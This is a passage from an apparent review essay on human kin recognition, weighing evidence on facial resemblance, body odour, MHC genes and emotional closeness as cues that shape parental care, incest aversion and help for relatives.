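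His animal evidence goes against his prediction. Male rhesus monkeys leave the group they were born in, whereas male chimpanzees stay, so he expects rhesus fathers to be harder to match with their offspring. But he reports that rhesus monkeys in a matching task did better with fathers than with mothers, and chimpanzees did better with mothers.

### Do men give more to children who look like them?

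Even a weak likeness could influence fathers if they pay attention to it. In a 2004 study, Apicella and Marlowe questioned 170 fathers, most of them at Heathrow Airport and a London railway station. The men rated how much their eldest child took after them in looks and personality, how faithful they thought the mother was, and how much time and attention they gave the child. Men who saw more resemblance reported giving more, after controlling for the child's age and sex, the father's working hours and several other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived resemblance went with 0.29 standard deviations more reported care, and the same increase in the mother's perceived fidelity went with 0.28 more.

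A man might look after a child partly to please its mother, so Apicella and Marlowe analysed separated fathers on their own. Among them, the figure for resemblance was 0.71, compared with 0.20 for men still living with or seeing the mother, and her fidelity no longer predicted care. They suggest that when a man doubts the mother, he relies more on the child's likeness. But only 36 separated men answered the questions about care, and a model with eight predictors gives unstable estimates from so few people. Separated fathers also differ greatly in how often they see their children, and one who sees his daughter every week has more chance to notice that she shares his sense of humour than one who sees her twice a year.

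All these answers came from the fathers themselves. *Who's the Daddy?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a Dutch survey of 90 parents, by Marianne Heijkoop and colleagues, that also relied on fathers' own answers. Fathers who said their eight- or nine-year-olds resembled them also reported being emotionally closer to them.

Ratings by strangers provide better evidence, because a father's affection cannot influence them. In the 2010 paper by Alvergne, Faurie and Raymond, a child's actual facial resemblance to a parent predicted how close fathers felt to the child, but not how close mothers felt. Stone also cites their 2009 study in Senegal as evidence that fathers invest more in children who resemble them. As with the 1995 result, a significant link for fathers and no significant link for mothers does not establish that the two links differ. Strangers' ratings could also still reflect a father's involvement,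 since a child who spends more time with its father may copy his expressions.

Apicella and Marlowe suggest that, before there were mirrors, a man could have compared a child with his own mother, his brothers, or the parts of his body he could see. They add that a brother's face would be a useful guide only if the brother were not the child's father.

### Are men more sensitive than women to a child's likeness?

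If resemblance is a cue to paternity, it should matter more to men than to women, who already know which children are theirs. Steven Platek and colleagues tested this in 2002 and 2003 by blending participants' faces with a child's. Participants saw five blended faces at a time and answered questions such as which child they would be most likely to adopt. In both studies, men chose the face with their own features more often than women did.

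DeBruine's 2004 paper, *Resemblance to self increases the appeal of child faces*, describes four weaknesses in the method. The sets mixed children made from men's and women's faces, so a general preference for children made from men's faces would have looked like men preferring their own features. In the second study, participants saw the child with their own features more often than any other, which may have made it more appealing. They also answered ten questions about the same five children, and women may have been more inclined to spread their choices fairly among them. Platek told her that women did tend to report choosing different faces each time. Finally, the blends did not look much like real children.

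DeBruine corrected all four in an experiment with 23 men and 30 women, using infants between 15 and 27 weeks old. Each of the five questions showed a different baby's face in five versions, one blended with the participant's face and the others with the faces of four other people of the same sex. Someone guessing would choose their own blend once in the five questions, on average. Women chose it 1.37 times on average and men 1.26, a small difference in the opposite direction from Platek's results. Participants chose their own blends significantly more often than other people chose those same blends, and the preference was stronger where independent judges saw a closer likeness.

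DeBruine's sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest difference between the sexes, but a much larger effect in men is unlikely. The participants' average age was 19, so most were only imagining parenthood. A preference that women share cannot be solely an adaptation for detecting paternity. It might come from a general response to kin, or from a liking for oneself and for familiar faces, which could also explain some of the results with adult faces.

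### Does affection create the likeness?

A father's belief that his child looks like him may be a result of his affection. In the experiment by Farmer and colleagues, people saw a trustworthy partner's face as more like their own. Observers also see more resemblance between two strangers if they believe the strangers are related. In a family, a man who trusts his partner, and so believes the child is his, could see his own features in it and also spend more time with it. Perceived resemblance and care would then be correlated in a survey even if the child's face had no influence on him.

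This would explain why studies of fathers' own opinions find a link so easily even though strangers can barely match babies to their parents. It also fits Apicella and Marlowe's finding that separated men reported less resemblance and less fidelity than other men. They think men may revise their opinion of a partner's fidelity during or after a break-up, and men could revise their opinion of a child's likeness too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have strangers rate the likeness in photographs taken at birth, then record what each father did over the next few years. They would also need to know what the mother and relatives had told him about the likeness, since he may be responding more to their comments than to the child's face.

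### Could doubts about paternity weaken sexual aversion?

If one kinship index controls both care and sexual aversion, a man who distrusts his partner and sees no resemblance to himself in his daughter should give her less care and feel less averse to sex with her. Pullman's survey offers little support for this, since biological fathers had nearly the same incest-propensity scores as non-biological fathers. If knowing that a girl is not his biological daughter makes so little difference to a man's score, suspecting it should make even less.

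But that score included the men's opinions of a fictional offender, which could have hidden a real difference. A better test would ask only about the father's own feelings and have strangers rate his daughter's likeness to him. It would also control for how much he looked after her when she was small, since a man who doubted she was his may have done less of this, which could itself have weakened the aversion.

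## Can people recognise kin by smell?

People could recognise kin by body odour in two ways. They could learn how each member of their family smells, as they learn a voice, or they could compare an unfamiliar smell with their own or their family's, which is called phenotype matching. People can learn the smell of someone unrelated just as well, so only phenotype matching could reveal a relative whom other cues had missed.

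### How a smell test works

Researchers usually ask people to sleep in a clean cotton T-shirt for one or more nights, wash with unscented soap and avoid perfume. In some studies the wearers also give up alcohol, garlic and curry. The researchers freeze the shirts until the test, then ask participants to sniff several and choose the one a particular relative wore. Someone guessing will be right half the time with two shirts and a third of the time with three.

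In *Body Odours Sampled at Different Body Sites in Infants and Mothers*, 28 mothers tried to pick their own baby's odour from three samples. Guessing would produce about nine correct choices on average. With armpit samples, 19 mothers chose correctly, and the chance of at least that many doing so by luck is about 2 in 10,000. With head samples, 15 chose correctly, the fewest that would meet the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The chance of 15 or more by luck is 2.2%, and the chance of 14 or more is 5.03%. Yet 23 of the 28 mothers said the head was where they most liked to smell their baby.

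Nineteen of the 28 mothers (68%) chose correctly, but some of them were guessing. If 52% recognised their baby's smell and the other 48% guessed, a third of the guessers would be right, and the total would be 68%.

### How quickly do people learn a baby's smell?

Russell, Mendelson and Peeke (1982), in *Mothers' identification of their infant's odors*, found that mothers could identify their baby by smell six hours after birth, with only a single exposure, and did no better at 48 hours. Porter, Cernoch and McLaughlin (1983), in *Maternal recognition of neonates through olfactory cues*, had similar results with mothers who had spent little time with their babies and were tested one or two days after birth. Kaitz and colleagues (1987), in *Mothers' recognition of their newborns by olfactory cues*, found that 90% of women succeeded after ten minutes to an hour of contact, and all succeeded after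 more than an hour. The study excluded women with an obviously poor sense of smell, which helps explain the high success rate.

Evidence conflicts on whether fathers can identify their newborns by smell. Russell and colleagues found that they could not, but Porter, Balogh and colleagues (1986), in *Recognition of kin through characteristic body odors*, found that fathers, grandmothers and aunts could do so when choosing between two garments.

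A woman doesn't need a genetic link to a baby to learn its smell. In Kaitz and Eidelman (1992), *Smell-recognition of newborns by women who are not mothers*, childless women held an unrelated infant for an hour, and most of them could then identify it by smell. New mothers do not seem to be especially good at this either. In *Postpartum factors related to mother's recognition of newborn infant odours*, they were no better than other women at recognising an unfamiliar infant's shirt that they had smelled beforehand. A mother who took the wrong baby home from hospital would presumably learn its smell just as fast. Smell helps her pick out the baby she has been caring for, but she can't use it to tell whether the baby is hers.

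Babies also learn their mother's smell through contact. Cernoch and Porter reported in *Recognition of maternal axillary odors by infants* (1985) that breast-fed babies about two weeks old could distinguish their mother's underarm odour from that of other women, including other breastfeeding mothers. They showed no sign of recognising their father's odour, and bottle-fed babies showed no sign of recognising their mother's. Bottle-fed babies are just as closely related to their mothers, so the difference probably comes from time spent against the mother's skin.

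Babies may recognise their father's smell by seven months. Gilbert, in *Make Room for Daddy*, describes a 2026 experiment by Antonia Düfeld and Sarah Jessen, who recorded brain activity in 30 seven-month-olds while a T-shirt lay on each baby's chest. One brain response was stronger to fearful than to happy male faces when the shirt was the baby's own father's, but not when it was another father's. Düfeld and Jessen had fixed their analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. But most babies have had long contact with their fathers by that age, so learning alone could explain the result.

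### Do relatives smell alike?

Matching can work only if relatives smell more alike than other people do. Porter's group tested this in *Odor signatures and kin recognition* (1985) by asking people to match the odours of strangers. Participants matched mothers with their children more often than chance would predict, but could not reliably match husbands with wives. Couples share a home and usually their meals, so the likeness between mother and child probably comes at least partly from their genes. Ables, Kay and Mateo used rats instead of human judges in *Rats assess degree of relatedness from human odors* (2007). They let the rats get used to one person's odour, then tested whether the rats treated other people's odours as similar or different.

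The chemical evidence is less clear. *Chemical signatures of social information in Barbary macaques* reports that each monkey had a distinct odour, but whether relatives had similar odours depended on the method of analysis.

Brothers and sisters can recognise each other's smell. *Human kin recognition by olfactory cues* (Porter and Moore, 1981) found that children could identify a T-shirt their sibling had worn, and that parents could tell apart the shirts of two of their own children. In a 1986 study, adults recognised a sibling's smell after living apart for between one month and two and a half years. They had all lived with that sibling before, so these results show a lasting memory for a smell, not an ability to detect kinship.

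Weisfeld, Czilli and colleagues (2003), in *Possible olfaction-based mechanisms in human kin recognition and inbreeding avoidance*, tried to distinguish learning from matching. In their first study, 22 adults identified the odours of acquaintances as accurately as those of relatives, which suggests that people learn these odours. But they often mistook one relative for another, as expected if relatives smell alike. In the second study, 18 mothers could identify their biological children but not their stepchildren, and 37 children could identify full siblings but not half-siblings or step-siblings. Weisfeld and colleagues took this as evidence of matching.

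Differences in contact could produce the same pattern. In the student samples that Sznycer and colleagues studied, younger siblings had lived with full siblings for much longer than with half-siblings or step-siblings, and the same was probably true in these families. A mother has also usually held and washed her own child since birth, while a stepchild may have joined the family at seven or eight. Still, it is odd that mothers could not learn the smell of a stepchild in their own home when childless women learned the smell of a stranger's baby in an hour. The stepfamily groups may have been too small to show that mothers had this ability. A better test would compare biological children with children adopted at birth.

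### Do family members dislike each other's smell?

Schneider and Hendrix (2000), in *Olfactory sexual inhibition and the westermarck effect*, proposed that smell produces the sexual indifference between people who grow up together. They thought the aversion develops in an early sensitive period, is stronger in women, and is directed at the person as much as at the scent. Wolf similarly suggested that children nursed by the same woman might come to smell alike.

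The main evidence comes from the third study by Weisfeld and colleagues, which asked family members to compare each other's odours with those of strangers. Only fathers and daughters, and brothers and sisters, disliked each other's smell. Siblings could recognise each other by smell only if they were of opposite sexes. Inbreeding avoidance would explain why the dislike appeared between the sexes, but not why there was no mutual dislike between mothers and sons, whose children would be as inbred as those of a father and daughter. Participants chose between a relative's shirt and a stranger's, so someone who picked the stranger's may have liked a new smell rather than disliked the relative's.

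Ferdenzi, Schaal and Roberts (2010), in *Family Scents*, asked members of nine families to rate each odour separately, from −4 to +4. They expected children who had reached puberty and their opposite-sex parents to dislike each other's smell, but did not find this. On average, parents rated the smell of their own opposite-sex adolescent child at 0.78 and that of an unfamiliar child at −0.33. But only three of the ten adolescents were girls, and two of the nine fathers did not take part, so the study could hardly test the father-daughter aversion that Weisfeld and colleagues had reported.

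The same families took a recognition test, in which mothers succeeded but fathers and children did not. Each person chose between two shirts three times, and Ferdenzi and colleagues assumed that a guesser would always get one or two right. But a guesser has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and the same chance of getting all three wrong, so about two of 18 guessers would have a perfect score. The recognition results need recalculating before anyone relies on them, but the pleasantness ratings are unaffected.

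### What do MHC genes do, and can people smell them?

MHC genes, called HLA genes in humans, help the immune system identify infections. They produce molecules that hold protein fragments on the surface of cells, where immune cells called T cells can inspect them and attack if a fragment is foreign. Each version of a molecule holds some fragments better than others, so a person who inherits two different versions of a gene can display fragments from a wider range of germs than someone who inherits the same version twice. An animal that chose a mate with different MHC genes would have offspring with more varied immune defences, and would also tend to avoid mating with close relatives.

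One theory is that people smell the protein fragments that MHC molecules bind. Each type of MHC molecule binds its own set, so the fragments carry information about a person's genes. In *Major histocompatibility complex peptide ligands as olfactory cues*, Milinski and colleagues added such fragments to people's own body odour, and the participants preferred the fragments that fitted their own MHC molecules. In mice, similar fragments can end a pregnancy, but *Absence of Evidence for MHC–Dependent Mate Selection within HapMap Populations* notes that this depends on the vomeronasal organ, a second smell organ that is not known to work in humans.

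HLA genes would be an unreliable guide to kinship even if people could smell them perfectly. They lie close together on one chromosome, so a child normally inherits them from each parent as a single block. Each parent has two blocks and passes one to each child. The table shows the chances that two relatives inherited the same blocks from their common ancestors.

| Relatives | r | No shared block | One shared block | Two shared blocks |
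|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1/2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First cousins | 1/8 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

A quarter of full siblings share no HLA block, so someone judging by HLA alone would take them for unrelated. Another quarter share both and would seem more closely related than a parent and child. Combining HLA with the smell produced by many other genes would improve the estimate. So would comparing a person's smell with the smells of several family members, as some animals appear to do.

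### The T-shirt study and later attempts to repeat it

In 1995, Claus Wedekind and colleagues asked women to smell T-shirts that men had worn. Neither the women nor the experimenters knew who had worn which shirt. The women preferred the odour of men whose MHC genes differed from their own, but women taking the contraceptive pill preferred the odour of men whose MHC genes were similar. Because the pill mimics some of the hormonal conditions of pregnancy, researchers suggested that pregnant women might prefer the company of kin who could help them.

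Roberts, Gosling and colleagues (2008), in *MHC-correlated odour preferences in humans and the use of oral contraceptives*, tested this more directly by comparing the same women before and after they started the pill, and included a group who never took it. Overall, women did not rate the odours of MHC-similar and MHC-dissimilar men differently. Single women preferred the odours of MHC-similar men, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism for choosing mates, since single women are presumably the most likely to be looking for a mate.

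A recent experiment also went against Wedekind's result. *Female-mediated selective sperm activation may remodel major histocompatibility complex-based mate choice decisions* covered 110 pairings of a woman with a man's odour, and the women's ratings hardly changed over four rounds. According to AlphaGalileo's *Sexual selection*, they preferred the odours of MHC-similar men, but sperm from MHC-dissimilar men swam better in the women's follicular fluid, the liquid that surrounds the egg.

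*MHC Class II Heterozygosity Associated With Attractiveness of Men and Women* summarises the odour experiments up to about 2021 as mostly showing a preference for dissimilarity. However, a 2008 study found no preference and a 2025 study found the reverse, so one can say at most that any such preference is weak or depends on circumstances that researchers have not identified.

### Do couples have different MHC genes?

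If people choose partners by the smell of their MHC genes, couples should differ in those genes more than chance would predict. But couples often share ancestry, which makes them more alike across the whole genome. Chaix, Cao and Donnelly (2008), in *Is Mate Choice in Humans MHC-Dependent?*, allowed for this by comparing similarity in the MHC region with similarity in the rest of the genome. European American spouses were unusually different in the MHC region, but African spouses were not. Derti and colleagues showed, in *Absence of Evidence for MHC–Dependent Mate Selection within HapMap Populations*, that the European American result depended on a few data points and did not replicate.

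Larger studies have not consistently supported the idea that people choose spouses whose MHC genes differ from their own. *MHC-Dependent Mate Selection within 872 Spousal Pairs of European Ancestry* found that spouses were no more different in their MHC genes than men and women who were not married to each other, and concluded that MHC plays a negligible role in choosing a spouse. A study of 930 couples, *Genetic variation in the odorant receptors family 13 and the mhc loci*, found that spouses were alike in one part of the MHC region and different in another. In the earlier results it lists, couples differed in two populations, showed no strong pattern in seven, and were unusually similar in two studies.

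Kromer, Hummel and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of HLA on human partnership and sexual satisfaction*, found that among 508 people, those whose HLA genes differed more from their partner's were more satisfied with the relationship. Smell might explain this, but the study measured satisfaction and genes, so it cannot show that smell was responsible.

These studies concern strangers and spouses, who are rarely close kin. Even a firm preference for MHC-dissimilar men would show only that women rank unrelated men this way, not whether smell affects their feelings about their brothers.

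### Do parents respond to genetic similarity in a child's smell?

Schäfer, Sorokowska and colleagues (2020) studied this directly in *Body odours as a chemosignal in the mother–child relationship*, determining the HLA genes of 164 mothers and their 226 children, aged from 0 to 18. For each child, the mother smelled six samples and chose the one she thought was her child's. One was her child's, four came from unfamiliar children of the same sex as her child, and one was an unworn shirt. Two of the unfamiliar children were in her child's age group, one with HLA genes similar to the mother's and one without. The other two differed in the same way but came from a different age group. Mothers who were guessing would choose each sample 16.7% of the time.

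| Sample | Share of mothers' choices |
|---|---|
| Own child | 35.2% |
| Unfamiliar child, same age group, HLA-dissimilar | 16.1% |
| Unfamiliar child, same age group, HLA-similar | 14.5% |
| Unfamiliar child, other age group, HLA-dissimilar | 10.1% |
| Unfamiliar child, other age group, HLA-similar | 7.9% |
| Unworn shirt | 16.2% |

Mothers chose their own child by smell about twice as often as chance would predict, and they avoided children of the wrong age. If they had recognised their child by its HLA genes, they should have mistaken HLA-similar strangers for their child more often than dissimilar ones, but they did not. This comparison is not decisive, because a stranger needed to share only one version of two HLA genes with the mother to count as similar, while her own child shares a whole block.

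Genetic similarity was slightly linked to how pleasant mothers found the odours. Mothers rated their own child's odour about seven points higher than the others on a 100-point scale. The HLA-similar child of the same age came second, with a rating not significantly different from their own child's (P = .068). Schäfer and colleagues suggest that mothers might therefore invest more in children with similar HLA genes, but this goes well beyond what ratings of a shirt's smell can show. Mothers also gave higher ratings to whichever sample they believed was their own child's, whether or not they were right. As with faces, it is hard to tell whether a mother liked a smell because she thought it was her child's or chose it because she liked it.

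Schäfer and colleagues reported partial support for the Westermarck hypothesis, based on sons aged 9 to 13. Mothers found their own son's smell less pleasant the more testosterone he had, but testosterone made no such difference to their ratings of unfamiliar boys. The correlation for their own sons was −.53 (P = .050), which implies a sample of about 14 boys. Mothers also failed to recognise or prefer their own child's smell at these ages, but that result covers sons and daughters together. They chose correctly 26.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% to 41.1% for the other age groups, though the confidence intervals overlap and age had no significant effect on which odours mothers preferred (P = .638). The preference returned at ages 14 to 18, when a son is more capable of fathering a child and a safeguard against inbreeding would matter most. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this problem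 and suggest that puberty makes a child's smell unfamiliar until the mother gets used to it again.

The same research group repeated the experiment with 56 fathers in *Body odours as putative chemosignals in the father-child relationship* (2024). Hedrih's *Fathers can recognize their own child based on body odor, study finds* (2024) reports that the fathers picked out their own child 33% of the time, nearly as often as mothers. HLA similarity affected neither recognition nor preference. Fathers liked their children's smell less as the children grew up, and the decline followed the stage of puberty in daughters but not in sons.

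This is the best evidence so far for a smell aversion between fathers and daughters, and it agrees with what Weisfeld and colleagues found in 2003. But the fathers had only 73 children, or about nine for each combination of sex and age group. Parents also seem to like older children's smell less in general. In *Babies Smell Wonderful to Their Parents, Teenagers Do Not*, Croy's group surveyed parents about 367 children and found that liking for a child's smell fell steadily between the age of three and adolescence. Liking a daughter's smell less is also not the same as being sexually averse to her.

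### Does smell affect whom people help or avoid?

The evidence that smell influences help for kin is correlational. *Olfaction in kin recognition and parental investment* (Robin, 2009) quotes the abstract of a study by Dubas, Heijkoop and Van Aken, in which fathers were more affectionate towards children whose smell they could identify, and ignored them less. Mothers reported less physical punishment of children whose smell they recognised. Dubas and colleagues suggested that men might use smell to judge whether a child is theirs. But recognising a child's smell shows only that the father has learned it, and he could learn an unrelated child's smell equally well. His affection may also explain the recognition, because affectionate fathers spend more time close to their children.

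Schäfer and colleagues mention the same difficulty with mothers who have trouble bonding with their child. These mothers neither recognise nor prefer the child's smell, and nobody knows whether this causes the bonding problem or results from it. Schäfer and colleagues also write that fathers invest more in children whose odour resembles their own. This would be better evidence of matching, but the paper they cite, by Alvergne, Faurie and Raymond, is about faces.

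Reviews of the field describe smell mainly as part of early attachment. *An integrative review* (2023) proposes that a child's odour strengthens the bond with its parents because it gives them pleasure and they learn to associate it with closeness, and that both effects weaken as the child grows. *Breastfeeding, bonding, and olfaction*, a review from December 2025, emphasises the first days of life, when a newborn can see little and smell can guide it to its mother. Porter's own review, *Olfaction and human kin recognition*, concludes only that the similar odours of close relatives "could facilitate kin recognition".

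On this evidence, people learn the smell of those they live with, and relatives smell somewhat alike. No study shows that a similar smell makes people more generous to a stranger or less attracted to one. Smell could still contribute to the kinship index without people noticing. Studies of people born without a sense of smell could help test this. If they help their siblings as much as other people do, and their aversion to sex with a sibling also increases with the years they lived together, then smell is not necessary for either response.

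## Does help for relatives follow an estimate of relatedness or emotional closeness?

People who help a brother or sister usually feel that they do it out of affection. They may not think about genes, and nobody could notice a kinship index directly. Psychologists who study friendship and marriage explain help by emotional closeness, which they usually measure by asking people to rate how close they feel to someone. Since people also tend to feel close to their close relatives, affection might be the only reason they favour them.

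### Three accounts of kinship and closeness

On the closeness-only account, people help relatives more only because they see more of them and grow fond of them, so a woman who felt equally close to her brother and her best friend would help them equally. On the premium account, kinship increases help beyond the effect of closeness, so she would help her brother more.

On the closeness-as-estimate account, affection is how people experience the kinship index. If a girl grew up with a boy, or saw her mother nurse him, her index for him would rise, and she would feel this as fondness. She would help an equally close friend just as much, but only because a system that evolved to recognise kin had responded to the friend too.

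### How mediation analysis works

Researchers test these accounts with mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Suppose that students would give up 40 dollars on average for a sibling and 20 dollars for a cousin. The total effect of being a sibling instead of a cousin is 20 dollars. Students also rate siblings three points closer than cousins on a ten-point scale and, among relatives of the same kind, each extra point of closeness goes with another 5 dollars. Then:

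total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

20 = (3 × 5) + 5

The indirect effect, 15 dollars, is the amount expected from the difference in closeness. The direct effect, 5 dollars, which researchers call the kinship premium, is the difference that remains between a sibling and a cousin who feel equally close.

If each point of closeness went with 6.67 dollars instead of 5, closeness would explain all 20 dollars and the premium would be zero. This would count against the premium account, but it would fit the closeness-only and closeness-as-estimate accounts equally well, because in both, help depends on closeness alone. Those two accounts differ on what creates closeness and whether it also reduces sexual interest, and the calculation tests neither.

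Measurement error can also produce a premium above zero. People rate closeness roughly, often in answer to one question, and random error in the ratings flattens the slope between closeness and help. If the true slope is 6.67 dollars but error flattens it to 5, the estimated premium will be 5 dollars even though the true premium is zero. Past favours may have the opposite effect. People grow fond of those who help them, which may account for some of the slope and make closeness look more important than it is.

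### Which relative would students save?

Korchmaros and Kenny (2001), in *Emotional Closeness as a Mediator of the Effect of Genetic Relatedness*, had college students choose which of their family members they would be most likely to give life-saving help. Emotional closeness explained part of the effect of relatedness on their choices, and a second paper in 2006 reached a similar conclusion. Korchmaros and Kenny's explanation is that people spend more time with closer kin and so become emotionally closer to them.

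The premium account predicts partial mediation, but an imperfect measure of closeness would produce it too. Korchmaros and Kenny also calculated relatedness from kinship categories such as sibling or cousin. Each category carries its own social duties, so any direct effect might come from a sense of duty to a brother, for example, rather than from relatedness itself.

*Biologically Costly Altruism Depends on Emotional Closeness* (Bressan, Colarelli and Cavalieri, 2009) reports that Daniel Kruger's 2003 comparison of siblings and friends found that people felt less "oneness", or overlap between themselves and the other person, with siblings. Yet *Is friendship akin to kinship?* (Ackerman, Kenrick and Schaller, 2007) reports that kinship still had its own effect on help in his data. This is hard to explain by closeness alone, because if siblings scored lower on oneness, it cannot have been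 the reason for any extra help they were offered. The lower score is not surprising, since people choose their friends partly for being like them and do not choose their siblings.

### Empathy and "oneness"

The idea of oneness came from a dispute over whether people ever help others selflessly. The psychologist Daniel Batson had argued that they do when they feel empathic concern, such as compassion and tenderness. In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, proposed that people who take another person's point of view come to see part of themselves in that person, so by helping that person they are partly helping themselves.

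The researchers asked 90 students in Arizona to describe a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose one of seven options, from no help to letting the person live with them rent-free, and the researchers weighted each option by how great a sacrifice other students had judged it to be. They measured oneness by having the students pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and rate how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the person.

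| Average score | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help (0 to 8.3) | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness (1 to 7) | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Without controls, each extra point of empathic concern was associated with 0.90 more points of help. This fell to 0.62 after the researchers controlled for distress and sadness, and to a non-significant 0.11 after they also controlled for oneness. Oneness still predicted help strongly, at 1.10. The pattern was the same among 74 students who imagined that the person had died and left two children, and among 263 who read about the eviction, the orphans or someone who needed to make a phone call.

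The table suggests why empathic concern predicted help less well than oneness did. Empathic concern hardly differed between acquaintances and relatives, while help was two-thirds higher for relatives. Oneness rose along with help, but perhaps partly because it reflected the type of relationship the student was describing. People say "we" of their friends and family, and these regressions did not control for the type of relationship.

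Batson and his colleagues published a reply. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues responded in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that a fair test has to measure all the plausible selfish motives reliably and then see whether empathy still predicts help. In 2002, *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, by Maner, Luce and colleagues, applied this standard to one of the experimental procedures that had supported Batson and reported "still no evidence for altruism". Batson's side has not conceded. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) sets out his view that people who feel empathy for strangers are extending to them the care that parents feel for children.

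Much of this dispute does not bear on kin recognition. Hamilton's rule concerns the effects of help on reproduction, so a mother can care about her child with no thought for herself and still raise her inclusive fitness. But Cialdini and colleagues also suggested that oneness might be a response to cues of shared genes, such as kinship, familiarity and similarity, which is close to the view that emotional closeness serves as an estimate of relatedness. If so, it was a poor estimate, because students felt about as much oneness with good friends (4.52) as with close relatives (4.57).

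Their data are also too limited to rule out a kinship premium. Relatives received a little more help than friends in all five comparisons across the three studies, but none of the differences was significant, and each group had only 16 to 22 people. When the person had left two orphans, help for relatives averaged 9.01 out of a possible 9.2, so there was almost no room for relatives to score higher than friends.

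### How large is the kinship premium?

Curry, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Altruism in social networks*, tested whether people are more willing to help relatives than friends they feel equally close to. They asked 111 people how close they felt to each of 12 relatives and friends, some from their inner circle and some more distant, and how willing they would be to help them. People were more willing to help family than friends, even after the researchers controlled for closeness. The researchers had expected this because people can gain from helping relatives through both shared genes and returned favours, but from helping friends only through returned favours.

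Hackman, Danvers and Hruschka (2015), in *Closeness is Enough for Friends, but Not Mates or Kin*, asked 284 Americans and 63 Indians how much of an imaginary 75-dollar reward they would give up to benefit various people. With closeness held constant, participants would give up 9.70 dollars more for genetic relatives (95% confidence interval 6.50 to 12.80), or about 13% of the reward. The amounts did not differ significantly between the two countries, although a sample of 63 Indians is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

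Closeness explained most, and often all, of the extra generosity towards close friends. This makes it less likely that the kinship premium comes only from imprecise ratings, since the same imprecision should have left a premium for friends too. But people may rate their relatives less accurately than their friends, for example because they feel they ought to be close to their family.

Participants also gave up 8.30 dollars more for their mates, who are not normally relatives. Closeness alone therefore doesn't explain the help given to either relatives or mates, but the premium for mates shows that such a premium need not come from relatedness. Couples often share children and a household budget, so money given to a spouse can still benefit the giver. Some of the kinship premium could have similar causes, such as a duty to support one's family or the expectation that a brother will still be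 around in 30 years. If relatedness itself causes the premium, it should be about twice as large for full siblings as for half-siblings who feel equally close. Comparing all relatives with all friends cannot test this.

### Does closeness matter less when help is dangerous?

Bressan and colleagues predicted that people would rely on emotional closeness when deciding whether to do small favours, which a grateful recipient can return, but on more reliable signs of kinship when helping might kill them. They asked 170 students at an American university about a full sibling (103 students), a half-sibling (40) or a step-sibling (27). The students reported how often they did small favours for the sibling, and how likely they would be to donate a kidney or enter a burning building for them.

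Emotional closeness was the best predictor of small favours for every kind of sibling, and explained about a third of the variation in each group. It predicted life-saving help only among step-siblings, where it explained 23% of the variation. Among half-siblings, the best predictor of life-saving help was how long they had lived together. Those who had lived together for nine years or more were significantly more willing to take the risk than those who had never lived together. Bressan and colleagues conclude that closeness serves as a substitute cue to kinship when better cues are missing.

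This would reconcile the premium account with the closeness-as-estimate account, but the evidence is thin. Full siblings scored an average of 4.54 out of 5 for life-saving help, which left little variation for closeness to predict. The half-siblings who differed most in coresidence were in groups of about ten. Bressan and colleagues also did not record whether half-siblings shared a mother or a father, and children usually stay with their mother when parents separate. The half-siblings who had lived with the student for a long time may therefore have been the maternal ones, some of whom the student had seen as newborns in their mother's care.

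The comparison is also between small favours that students reported having done and a burning building that they had to imagine. The link with closeness might disappear for dangerous help because danger changes how people decide, or because people asked about an imaginary fire answer as a good brother or sister should.

### Imagined help and actual help

In *Kinship and altruism* (2007), Madsen, Tunney and colleagues pointed out that Hamilton's rule concerns helpers who make a real sacrifice, whereas earlier human studies had either been correlational or involved only imaginary or trivial sacrifices. They ran their own experiment in more than one culture.

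Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, used travel time to measure the effort of visiting relatives. They asked 355 German and Dutch people to list all their living relatives and report how long it took to reach each one, when they had last met and how close they felt, from 1 to 10. This produced 4,867 pairs of relatives, not counting those who lived together. At a given travel time, weekly contact was about 4.6 times as likely with a parent, child or full sibling (r = 1/2) as with relatives such as grandparents, aunts and half-siblings (r = 1/4), and seven times as likely as with relatives such as first cousins (r = 1/8).

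Once Pollet and colleagues controlled for closeness, the differences in weekly contact among the more distant relatives disappeared. The advantage of parents, children and full siblings shrank but remained significant. They conclude that closeness explains how people treat distant kin, but that something else also affects how they treat their nearest kin. The monthly contact results fit this division less well, because people were still more likely to see relatives with r = 1/4 than those with r = 1/8.

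The researchers used real behaviour, but they inferred willingness to travel from distance and recent contact, so a mother who visits her son counts as evidence that he would travel to her. One trip to the family home may also count as contact with both parents and a sister. The participants' average age was 29, when many people still depend on their parents, and the group with r = 1/2 included both parents and siblings. Comparing full siblings with half-siblings at equal emotional closeness would have been more informative than comparing parents with aunts.

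Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Dunbar (2026), in *Altruism among siblings vs. friends in a contemporary affluent population*, found mixed results in a survey of the help that 1,254 younger and middle-aged Finns had actually received.

| Kind of help received | From full siblings | From friends |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare | 45.5% | 36.7% |
| Financial support | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Practical help | 45.1% | 58.3% |

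The difference in financial support was not significant. The researchers think childcare comes mainly from kin because it takes more of the helper's time and responsibility than practical help does. Siblings who look after a niece or nephew are also helping a child related to them by 1/4. The pattern fits Hamilton's rule and agrees with earlier work, cited by Bressan and colleagues, in which people did more everyday favours for friends but preferred relatives for more demanding help, such as donating a kidney.

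Still, more than a third of these Finns had received childcare from a friend. Friends with children of the same age can take turns looking after them. Practical help may come from friends mainly because they live nearer, or because most people have more friends than siblings. The published percentages also do not compare siblings and friends who feel equally close, so they cannot show whether people help siblings more than equally close friends.

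### Do women treat friends like kin?

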